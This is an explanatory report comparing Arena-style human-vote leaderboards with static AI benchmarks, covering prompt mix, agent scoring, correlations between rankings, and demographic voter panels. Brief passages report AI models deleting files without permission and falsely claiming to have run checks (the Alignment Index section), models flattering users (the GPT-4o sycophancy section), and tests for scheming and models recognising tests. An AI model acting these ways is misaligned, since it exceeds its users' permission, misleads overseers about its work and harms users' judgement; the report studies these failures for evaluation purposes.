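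Arena has a commercial interest in its argument. On 16 September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a service that sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of voters' reactions. Customers also get samples of the underlying feedback, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. According to Sacra, they pay based on how many battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more.

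Annualised revenue from the service (current sales scaled up to a full year) passed $30 million by January 2026 and $100 million by June. The chief executive acknowledged to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, that this income depends on continued use and isn't guaranteed to recur. Investors put in $150 million in January, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and another $200 million in October, at $3.1 billion.

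Arena therefore ranks the companies that pay it, and a strict cap on private versions might reduce its sales. By April 2025, when it answered the audit without accepting a cap, Arena had already run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. It had no paid service until five months later, so sales can't be why it originally allowed so many private versions. The audit also contains no evidence that Arena has changed a rating to please a developer. The commercial interest is still a reason to publish the scores of all tested versions, because outsiders could then check how much each company gained by choosing among them.

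Static benchmarks have similar conflicts of interest. OpenAI created GSM-8K, HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified, and has reported its own models' scores on them. It also paid for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written for Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the contributing mathematicians learned of OpenAI's role only after they had done the work. Epoch AI withheld some of the problems from OpenAI to check whether its models did as well on problems the company had never seen.

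## Which tasks each method covers

Even if nobody has gamed a score, it measures performance only on the tasks used to produce it. Researchers have to classify an arena's prompts after the voting to find out which tasks it covered. Designers of static benchmarks choose the tasks themselves, but they may prefer tasks that are easy to collect or grade over those that users care about.

### What visitors ask

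Chiang and colleagues sorted Chatbot Arena's early prompts by topic. They used a language model to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then grouped prompts with similar lists into 600 clusters of at least 32 prompts each. The topics included poetry, travel plans, medical questions and databases, and the largest cluster held only about 1% of the prompts.

The clusters show that visitors ask about many topics, but a broad subject split among many clusters can still make up a large share of prompts. Python games, basic Python, database queries and multi-threading in C++ each had their own cluster, with 0.2% or 0.3% of prompts. When LMArena sorted prompts from mid-2025 into broader categories, code made up about a quarter of them.

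| Category (a prompt can be in several) | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Following specific instructions | 21.0% |
| More than one turn | 17.8% |
| Long prompts | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% |

Changes in these shares over time are less reliable because LMArena switched to a different language model to label the prompts. In a small test, the old model found 89% of the prompts that gave specific instructions, but 43% of the prompts it put in that category didn't belong there. The new model found 70%, and 11% of the prompts it put in the category didn't belong. The new model would therefore apply the label about half as often to the same prompts, and LMArena attributes most of the category's apparent decline to the switch. The test also implies that the new model labels about 20% more prompts as hard, so the switch may explain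 part of the reported rise in hard prompts too.

Slightly more than half of the mid-2025 prompts were in English, down from 77% in the first nine months. Many of the other languages get too few votes for a useful ranking. A language with 0.5% of the 9.2 million votes behind the November 2026 text leaderboard would get about 216 battles per model if they were spread evenly over the 427 models. The margin of error would then be about 46 rating points, far larger than the gaps between the leading models.

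Early conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, but since 2025 visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both see the previous winning answer. About 30% of votes in the 2025 data were cast in these later rounds. All the Gemini models did worse in later rounds than in first rounds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash dropped less when the previous winning answer came from another Gemini model. An arena with more long conversations could therefore rank the same models differently.

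### Arena prompts and ordinary chatbot use

Coding is far more common in Arena than in ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, about a sixth of its share in Arena. Practical guidance, looking for information, and writing made up nearly 80% of use. About two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or comment on text the user supplied.

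LMArena can put a prompt in several categories, whereas the ChatGPT study gives each message one main purpose, which makes coding look rarer in the ChatGPT study. This is unlikely to account for a sixfold difference.

"Ordinary use" also varies by product. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* put computer and mathematical tasks at 36% of use on Claude's website, a larger share than coding had in Arena. Arena's mix of tasks may be better suited to choosing a model for a software team than for a general office.

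The share of coding prompts can decide which model ranks first. Suppose Model A leads Model B by 50 rating points on coding and trails by 10 on everything else. Model A then leads by about 6 points overall if coding makes up 26% of prompts, but trails by about 8 if it makes up 4%.

Arena probably under-represents private and confidential work. Visitors must agree that the site can publish their conversations, so they have good reason not to paste in a contract, a medical letter or a company's accounts. Comparing the same people's prompts inside and outside an arena would help measure this. Scale Labs has roughly this kind of data for its own users, with 583,043 prompts from ordinary chats and 108,176 from battles. However, it identifies professions from résumés, so its users aren't a sample of the general public.

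### Why easy prompts hide differences

If two models both answer a question well, a vote between them reveals little about which is more capable. Chiang and colleagues illustrated this by comparing GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python, 67% on poetry, 58% on travel plans and 53% on film recommendations.

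With 30 prompts per topic, the margin of error is as much as 18 points, so only the larger differences are reliable. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was also closely related to one of the models being compared. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. This bias could have raised GPT-4's win rates, but it doesn't readily explain why they were so much higher for code than for films.

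Mixing easy and hard prompts shrinks the gap between models. Suppose A beats B in 64% of battles on hard prompts, a lead of 100 rating points, and that voters split evenly on the rest. If 37% of prompts are hard, A's overall win rate is

0.37 × 64% + 0.63 × 50% = 55.2%

This lead is only 36 points, and telling it from an even match takes about 350 battles, compared with about 50 if all the prompts are hard. About 130 of those 350 battles would be on hard prompts, which would be more than enough to detect a lead on their own, so adding the easy prompts makes the result less clear.

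### Expert and occupational leaderboards

In November 2025 Arena introduced a leaderboard for the most demanding prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena selects these prompts for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. It also added eight occupational leaderboards that month, for fields such as law, medicine, business and software.

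LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives an example from December 2025. Grok 4.1 scored 1,465 on general prompts and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460, a difference too small to matter. On expert prompts, Claude scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440, so Claude would be expected to win about 65% of decisive battles. Models that reason at length before answering also tended to gain on expert prompts, by a median of 15 points, while other models lost a median of 9.

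These narrower leaderboards have fewer votes, so their margins of error are wider. If 5.5% of a model's votes are on expert prompts, a margin of ±5 points overall becomes about ±21 on those prompts. A gap of 105 points is still far too large to be due to chance. The same analysis found that Opus 4.5 gained 85 points on expert prompts without extended reasoning and 52 with it, but this 33-point difference is much less certain.

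The word "expert" is also ambiguous. A help page from Arena (2026) describes the prompts as written by "expert contributors", but the changelog describes selecting them based on the prompts themselves. A difficult exam question could therefore qualify even if the student who pasted it in can't check the answer. The occupational leaderboards likewise sort prompts by field, so someone with no medical training can vote on medical answers. Harder prompts give models more chance to differ, but also make it harder for voters to recognise the better answer.

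Arena has also started collecting votes from people who didn't come to compare models. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. These votes have counted towards the leaderboards since May. The prompts tend to be longer and harder, involve more coding, and follow earlier conversation. They may resemble real work more closely, but they also add to coding's already large share.

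The new votes had new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as style control adds one for length.

### Measuring agents without battles

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Comparing two agents side by side is impractical when each might spend an hour building a website, so in June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that doesn't use battles (Arena, 2026). The site assigns each visitor's session to one randomly chosen, anonymous model and measures how the work goes.

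In one week, visitors set 160,480 agent tasks:

- 17.5% involved writing code and 8.9% debugging it
- 10.8% were research, and 10.6% planning or brainstorming
- 10.2% involved images or video
- 9.1% produced documents

Writing and debugging code together made up 26%, about the same as coding's share of chat prompts a year earlier. But the sessions were much longer than chats, averaging 16.5 tool uses.

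The score compares each model with the average model:

effect of model A = average result in sessions given to A − average result if every model were equally likely

Because the assignment is random, no model systematically gets easier tasks or more patient users. The calculation gives recent sessions more weight. A model's score can still fall even if the model doesn't change, because adding a strong competitor raises the average.

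By November 2026 Arena (2026) was averaging four measures, which it calls signals, with equal weight:

- **Task completion** is how often users confirm that the agent has finished the task.
- **Praise versus complaint** compares positive and negative comments in the user's messages.
- **Steerability** reflects how well the agent follows the user's wishes and responds to corrections.
- **Bash reliability** is how rarely the agent makes mistakes in its commands to the computer.

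Even with random assignment, users choose whether to give feedback, which can bias the scores. Suppose Models A and B each succeed on 60% of tasks. With A, half of all users click to approve or disapprove, whatever the result. With B, half of the satisfied users click, but only a quarter of the dissatisfied ones do, because the rest leave. If only tasks with a click count, A scores 60% and B scores 75%. Measures that don't need a click, such as bash reliability, avoid this problem but show less directly whether users got what they wanted.

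A model's score can depend as much on how a measure is defined as on the data. Until September 2026, steerability measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got the task right immediately got no credit. The bash measure had a similar flaw: it measured how long a model took to recover from an error and ignored sessions without errors. Arena changed both definitions and noted that many models' bash scores had shifted.

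These rankings differ from those for chat. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on about 1.06 million agent sessions, Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points on 22 November. Gemini 4 Carbon, first on the text leaderboard that day, came seventh. The difference could come from the tasks, the scoring method or the models' effort settings. The median task cost $33.11 and took about an hour with Fable 5.2, compared with $2.17 and 17 minutes with Gemini. On task completion alone, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable.

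### Factual errors and unsafe behaviour

Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their platform measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. Even a disastrous error hardly affects a rating if it is rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 battles, and each time loses a battle it would otherwise have won, its win rate falls by 0.1 percentage points, which lowers its rating by less than one point.

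Since July 2026, Arena has offered a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, which has a default weight of 25%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that readers have to switch this ranking on. Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles, counting a claim as true if credible sources on the internet support it. The ranking can therefore correct for voters who miss a wrong date, but not for those who miss a bad plan or a flawed argument whose individual claims are true.

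The Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, covers three kinds of failure in agent sessions: acting beyond the user's permission, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming to have finished a task that isn't finished. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

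If sessions were split evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would appear about three times, and three cases are compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 400. So the index can show that such failures happen, but it can't reliably rank models on the rarest ones.

A static test can create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. It uses an AI judge and checks the judge's scores against people's. With about 24 scenarios per behaviour, the test can expose a common weakness under pressure, but it can't show how often that pressure would arise in real use.

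### What static benchmarks contain

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well static benchmarks represent the abilities they are supposed to test. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no clear and agreed definition. Two tests of "reasoning" can therefore contain quite different tasks, such as logic puzzles in one and school arithmetic in the other, and rank models differently without either being wrong.

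About 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means their makers took tasks that were easy to obtain, such as questions from existing exams or benchmarks. Bean and colleagues give the example of exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models' results.

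The review gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, so its percentages don't describe the tests that most influence people's choice of model. Arena prompts are also a convenience sample, since nobody draws them from a list of the tasks people need done. Benchmark makers, however, could start with such a list.

Static benchmarks can include questions without a single correct answer. *Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, contains 1,346 professional tasks in 80 categories, including finance, healthcare, law and education. It grades open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. Each category has an average of only 17 tasks, so the results for a particular profession will be much less precise than the overall score.

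### When a benchmark becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

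The formula that turns strengths into win rates also shows why scores bunch together at the top. Treat each problem as an opponent, and suppose a model's strength rises by one unit on the formula's original scale. If all the problems are equally difficult, the effect on its score depends on where it started:

| Score before | Score after the same improvement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 73.1% |
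| 97.6% | 99.1% |

An improvement that adds 23 points in the middle of the score range adds only 1.5 at the top, which is less than one problem on a test of 42. Testers can still use a saturated benchmark to check whether a cheaper model has caught up, but they need harder questions to compare the top models.

When the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index, an average of ten benchmarks, it replaced saturated knowledge tests with harder business tasks. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 had the highest score on the new version, 51. Arena has no maximum score, so its ratings can't saturate in the same way, but they can bunch together if models improve until voters no longer notice differences between the models' answers to everyday prompts.

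### Coverage by type of task

| Type of task | Arenas | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing | Reach it directly, because people judge writing they asked for. They miss faults that take time to notice. | Reach it through rubrics or AI judges, which may not share the reader's taste. |
| Checkable reasoning | Include problems that visitors bring, but voters may not be able to check the answers. | Cover it well, as long as the answer key is right and the problems are hard enough. |
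| Long agent tasks | Can follow real projects and changing instructions, but rely partly on feedback that users choose to give. | Can test the finished work, for example by running code. They usually leave out the user who changes the request halfway through. |
| Minority languages | Accept any language, but get few votes in most of them. | Can give every model the same questions, if someone writes them. Translated questions may miss local subjects. |
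| Safety | Votes barely measure it. Agent sessions reveal some failures in real use. | Can create risky situations on purpose, but a model may recognise the test. |
| Rare but costly errors | Votes hardly register them. Millions of agent sessions could reveal some. | Can test for errors that someone has foreseen, but a few hundred cases can't measure a rate of 1 in 1,000. |

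## Whether votes and test scores predict each other and results in use

Arenas and static benchmarks cover different tasks, but their results could still agree. If models that score well on a test nearly always do well with voters, a developer can run the cheaper test and skip the votes. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a correlation, which is negative when one set of scores tends to fall as the other rises. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that either score predicts how much a model helps people, so researchers need a different kind of experiment to test that.

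### 160 benchmarks and four models

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Meta, compared human judgments of four versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with their results on 160 benchmarks, an unusually large number. The versions had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team paid 2,104 annotators to compare each version's answers with those of GPT-3.5, using 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people scored each comparison on a scale from 1 to 7.

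Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human judgments. Some of the best predictors had little obvious connection with chatting, such as MMLU's questions on nutrition. But benchmark scores didn't predict how annotators judged answers to open questions or language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse with annotators on safety and on prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to provoke, or that existing safety benchmarks are poor.

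Four models are too few to support much of this. With four, a correlation has to reach 0.95 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so if all 160 benchmarks had ranked them at random, about six or seven would have matched the annotators' order exactly. The models also come from one family and differ mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate, even if they have nothing else in common.

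The same problem affects two other results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations, but four models can't produce more than three. They also predicted each model's human scores from its benchmark results, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but two of the four models fall in size between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, so a guess halfway between those two models' scores might have been close too. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading too much into so small a sample.

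### When the test measures something users don't need

Benchmark scores were much worse at predicting votes on models that accept speech. For *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025), Li, Held and colleagues paid 484 people in the United States to speak to six systems and compare the written replies. All of the participants had used chatbots before. The researchers collected 7,500 votes, 500 for each pair of systems, and tested the systems on 20 speech benchmarks.

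No benchmark had a rank correlation with the votes above 0.49. On Kendall's tau, a stricter measure that compares the order of each pair of systems, the best result was 0.33. For six systems, that means the benchmark scores and the votes put 10 of the 15 pairs in the same order. GPT-4o came first on six of 14 types of speech task, more than any other system, but voters preferred a simple combination of two older programs, in which Whisper transcribed the speech and the small model Llama 3 8B responded to the transcript.

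Much of the mismatch comes from what people asked. Many of the benchmarks tested whether a model could recognise sarcasm, emotion or an accent, but about half of a sample of 100 requests were ordinary knowledge questions, such as "What is galaxy?", which can be answered from a transcript alone. When people explained their votes, 31% mentioned how detailed the answer was and 11% mentioned accuracy. GPT-4o may also have lost votes because its developer had tuned it for spoken replies, while the participants read text.

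With only six systems, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the study can't establish that speech benchmarks are useless. Only two benchmarks had a significant positive correlation with the votes. One of them asked systems to guess the speaker's age, and every system did worse than chance. Li and colleagues suspect that this benchmark captures some bias in the models' behaviour. The reversal at the top of the ranking is better evidence, because it is based on hundreds of votes for each pair of systems.

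Tests that resemble voters' questions tend to predict votes better. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) compared tests in Estonian with people's blind choices between answers and found correlations of 0.86 for school-style exams and 0.80 for word definitions. Li and colleagues cite correlations above 0.8 between Arena-style votes and text benchmarks such as MMLU.

An AI judge's rankings can also differ from those based on human votes. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), a judge compared every model's answers with those of one reference model. The resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with those the judge produced by comparing all the models with one another, but only 0.48 with Arena's human ranking. A tau of 0.48 means that about a quarter of model pairs were in the opposite order.

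### Better scores without more votes

A correlation between benchmark scores and votes across finished models can't show whether raising a model's score will also win it more votes. An experiment from October 2026, however, followed models through a second round of training. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same unfinished NVIDIA model and six days to turn it into a chatbot. The researchers tested the resulting chatbots on 20 benchmarks and collected blind votes online and at COLM, a conference on language models. They used NVIDIA's own finished chatbot as a reference.

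Because the benchmarks use different scales, Huang and colleagues measured each model's progress from the unfinished model to NVIDIA's:

progress = 100 × (model's score − unfinished model's score) / (NVIDIA's score − unfinished model's score)

If the unfinished model scores 20% and NVIDIA's scores 60%, a model that scores 50% has made 75% of the progress from the first score to the second. Each model's overall figure is the median over 12 capability benchmarks.

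Across the ten models, progress and human ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The best single predictor was WildBench, in which an AI judge marks answers to real users' requests, with a correlation of 0.95. Part of that match may come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. WildBench draws its tasks from WildChat, and visitors could pick a question from a bank taken mostly from the same collection. Competition mathematics didn't predict the votes, and the model with the best score on AIME 2026 came eighth of ten with voters.

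In the second round, each agent received the votes and conversations involving its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA's chatbot in style-controlled ratings, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 points. The changes in ratings and benchmarks had a correlation of −0.19, so models that gained more with voters did not tend to gain more on the tests.

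Two models illustrate how the measures can diverge. The one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the marking programs require. A voter might not have noticed the change in format. The same model also gave more help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of such help rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

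The lack of a link between the changes is only suggestive. With ten models, a measured correlation of −0.19 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The first round's ratings also used just 795 votes, or about 145 battles per model, so each rating has a margin of error of more than 50 points. Most of the individual gains could be noise, which pulls a correlation towards zero. Still, Huang and colleagues show that a correlation between finished models doesn't guarantee that work to raise test scores will win votes.

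### The two rankings in November 2026

The table compares the leading models on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November and on the composite benchmark index in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* from the following day. The index lists each effort setting of a model separately.

| Model | Arena text leaderboard | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1st, with 1,527 | Outside the top four |
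| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 8th, with 1,502 | 1st, with 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Not in the top 15 | 3rd, behind two settings of Fable 5.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | 30 |

The last row shows the largest contrast. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has less than half of Fable 5.2's index score. But it trails Fable by 21 rating points on Arena, so voters can be expected to prefer its answer over Fable's in about 47% of decisive battles.

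The two rankings also disagree about models from the same developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Neon slightly above Gemini 4 Carbon, but Arena has Neon 15 points below Carbon. OpenAI's models seem to do worse with voters than on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra could be missing from Arena's top 15 because it had too few votes, but on 22 October Arena already ranked GPT-5.6 Sol 21st and GPT-6.1 Sol 27th.

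Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. About 60% of the total comes from long tasks in which the model works as an agent, such as repairing software or completing a business project from thousands of files. None of the tasks resemble everyday chat. One index task costs $26.54 with Fable 5.2, compared with a median of $0.24 for a prompt on Arena's text leaderboard. An extra hour of work can determine whether a program runs, but it won't improve a reworded email much.

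The index also includes something like voting, though. Its largest office-work test, worth 15% of the total, partly uses AI judges to choose the more professional-looking of two submissions.

Whether the rankings agree also depends on the models' settings and the date of the comparison. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 57 at its maximum effort, 52 at its default and 43 at its lowest (*GPT-6 Astra*). The gap between its settings is larger than the gap between many rival models. Before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were added to the index, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first among the highest-scoring models. Carbon also led Arena on 28 October, so someone who compared the rankings then would have concluded that they agreed about the best model.

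Models can also compare differently from one version of a composite index to the next. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis then replaced one coding test with a harder version and added a test of office automation. In the new version, Astra tied for first with 53 points, six more than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Announcing the Intelligence Index v4.3*.

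### Why overall agreement can hide disagreement at the top

Two rankings can correlate almost perfectly across hundreds of models and still disagree about the first five. Suppose both measure the same general ability, but each also picks up something of its own, such as a taste for certain layouts or a particular mix of coding tasks. If the two extras are unrelated and equally large, then

correlation = ability² / (ability² + extras²)

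where "ability" and "extras" are standard deviations, which measure how widely the models spread on each. If ability has a standard deviation of 100 rating points across the whole list and each ranking's extras have one of 20, the correlation is 10,000/10,400, or 0.96. Among leaders whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 10, it falls to 100/500, or 0.20.

The second figure is realistic for the leaders. The top 15 ratings on Arena's November leaderboard have a standard deviation of about 9 points, while the small model Granite 4.1 8B is more than 200 points below the top model. Almost any sensible measure will rank Granite below all 15, and a correlation over the full list mostly reflects comparisons as easy as this.

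Five leading models appeared in both the September index and Arena's list of 22 October, though some at different effort settings. The two rankings put seven of the ten possible pairs in the same order, and in one of the other three, the Arena ratings differed by only a tenth of a point. That is some agreement, but far too little to choose between two particular models. The panel studies include a larger disagreement, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with recruited voters and 13th on the HELM benchmarks.

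A developer can therefore use a quick test to reject a weak model before asking anyone to vote, but to choose between two leading models, it needs results on tasks like those its users do.

### What people achieve with a model

Researchers measure what people get done with a model's help by giving them tasks, varying the help they receive and scoring the results. Rankings based on votes or test scores don't measure this.

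*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared models' benchmark scores and programmers' preferences with how well the programmers worked. The 243 programmers solved coding problems, some without AI and others with one of seven models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Models with higher benchmark scores made the programmers more productive, but large gaps in scores didn't produce equally large gaps in productivity. The programmers' preferences, measured by how often they accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, didn't correlate with their performance.

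For this task, the tests predicted useful results better than users' reactions did. Programmers accept a suggestion before they find out whether it works. However, those models are now obsolete, and accepting a suggestion isn't the same as choosing between two answers.

A medical trial at Oxford found a much wider gap between what models can do and what people achieve with them. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

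| | Models working alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used an AI model did no better than the control group. Some left important symptoms out of their messages. Others received the right suggestion but didn't include it in their answer. Neither tests of medical knowledge nor trials in which another AI model played the patient predicted these failures.

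A medical exam gives the model all the relevant facts in the question, so it can't measure whether the model would have asked for a missing one. Arena votes have the advantage of starting from whatever people type, but a visitor who leaves out a symptom can't tell that both answers address the wrong problem, and will probably vote for the one that reads better. The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Only another trial with people could show whether better questions help users, because the Oxford participants did badly even though the models, tested alone, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time.

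The outcome also depends on who uses the model and how. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Kenya. Some clinicians had an assistant built on an OpenAI model, which checked their notes as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI took part in the study and has an interest in the result. Unlike the Oxford participants, these users had medical training and didn't have to decide what to ask.

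People can also misjudge how much a model has helped them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the research organisation METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 developers had to do in their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The study was small and used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The developers' misjudgement matters more here, because they were experts judging their own work, and an arena voter usually has less experience of the task and much less time. But METR compared AI with no AI, so its result doesn't show that people would choose the worse of two models.

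### The preference for flattery

Votes can reward answers that are bad for the person voting. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and support their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Its account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), explains that the training had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers in a new way. OpenAI thought this had weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery.

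OpenAI released the update after the model did well on its benchmarks and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured flattery. The case shows that a model can pass both a set of static tests and a trial of users' preferences with a fault that becomes obvious within days of its release. It doesn't prove that ratings caused the fault, because the update combined several changes.

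Controlled experiments provide better evidence of cause. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering model or one more likely to disagree.

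People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated those answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Arena votes might favour flattery less strongly, because a voter who sees a flattering answer beside a frank one may notice the flattery.

Even a modest preference for flattery could change the order of the leading models. Suppose users ask for a judgement on their own ideas or behaviour in a tenth of prompts, and flattery raises a model's share of wins on those prompts from 50% to 60%. Its overall share would rise from 50% to 51%. That is a gain of seven rating points, equal to Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November 2026.

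Arithmetic or law tests scored against an answer key won't detect flattery, but a test designed to measure it can. For example, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models by measuring how often each sided with the user when other people wouldn't. A developer could run a test like that before every release, alongside any trial of what users prefer.

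## Studies in which the voters are known

In 2024 Chiang and colleagues expected Chatbot Arena's voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest language models, and acknowledged that this could bias the results. They reported no survey to confirm this, and it can't be checked against the voting logs, which don't record occupations. Other researchers have recruited or registered voters, recorded their traits and compared the rankings that different groups produce.

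These studies show that who votes affects the ranking. Groups of voters mostly agree on which models belong near the top, but they order closely matched models differently. Some of these differences are real, and many are small enough to be due to chance. Finding out why groups disagree is much harder than showing that they do.

Two companies that sell human data ran the largest of these studies. Prolific recruits paid participants for researchers and AI developers, and Scale AI supplies developers with data that people wrote or labelled. Both would gain if developers decided they needed to know who their voters were.

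### HUMAINE: a paid panel in two countries

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, an arena with recruited voters. All three work for Prolific. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They recruited from 22 overlapping groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. People could take part once for each group they belonged to, so a young Hispanic Democrat could take part three times.

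Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. They had to exchange at least three turns before voting, and the median conversation had six. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or kept pasting the same message, and the team removed anyone who received three warnings (less than 1.6% of participants). Each participant then chose the better model, or a tie, on five questions:

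- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- how smoothly the model handled the conversation and adapted to it
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

In HUMAINE, 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of verdicts on the overall winner. Most conversations probably gave people little to judge safety by, since 71.5% were requests for information, and common subjects included health, sport and cooking. HUMAINE therefore provides little evidence about which models are safe.

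To analyse the votes, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry formula so that a model's strength depends on the voter:

strength = baseline + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

The method estimates all the adjustments together. If age groups hardly differ overall, it shrinks every age adjustment towards zero, so a few lucky votes in one group can't easily produce a large apparent difference. The published leaderboard also reweights the groups to match census figures.

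Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement for each trait by averaging the gaps between each model's rank within a group and its overall rank.

| Trait | Average change in a model's rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

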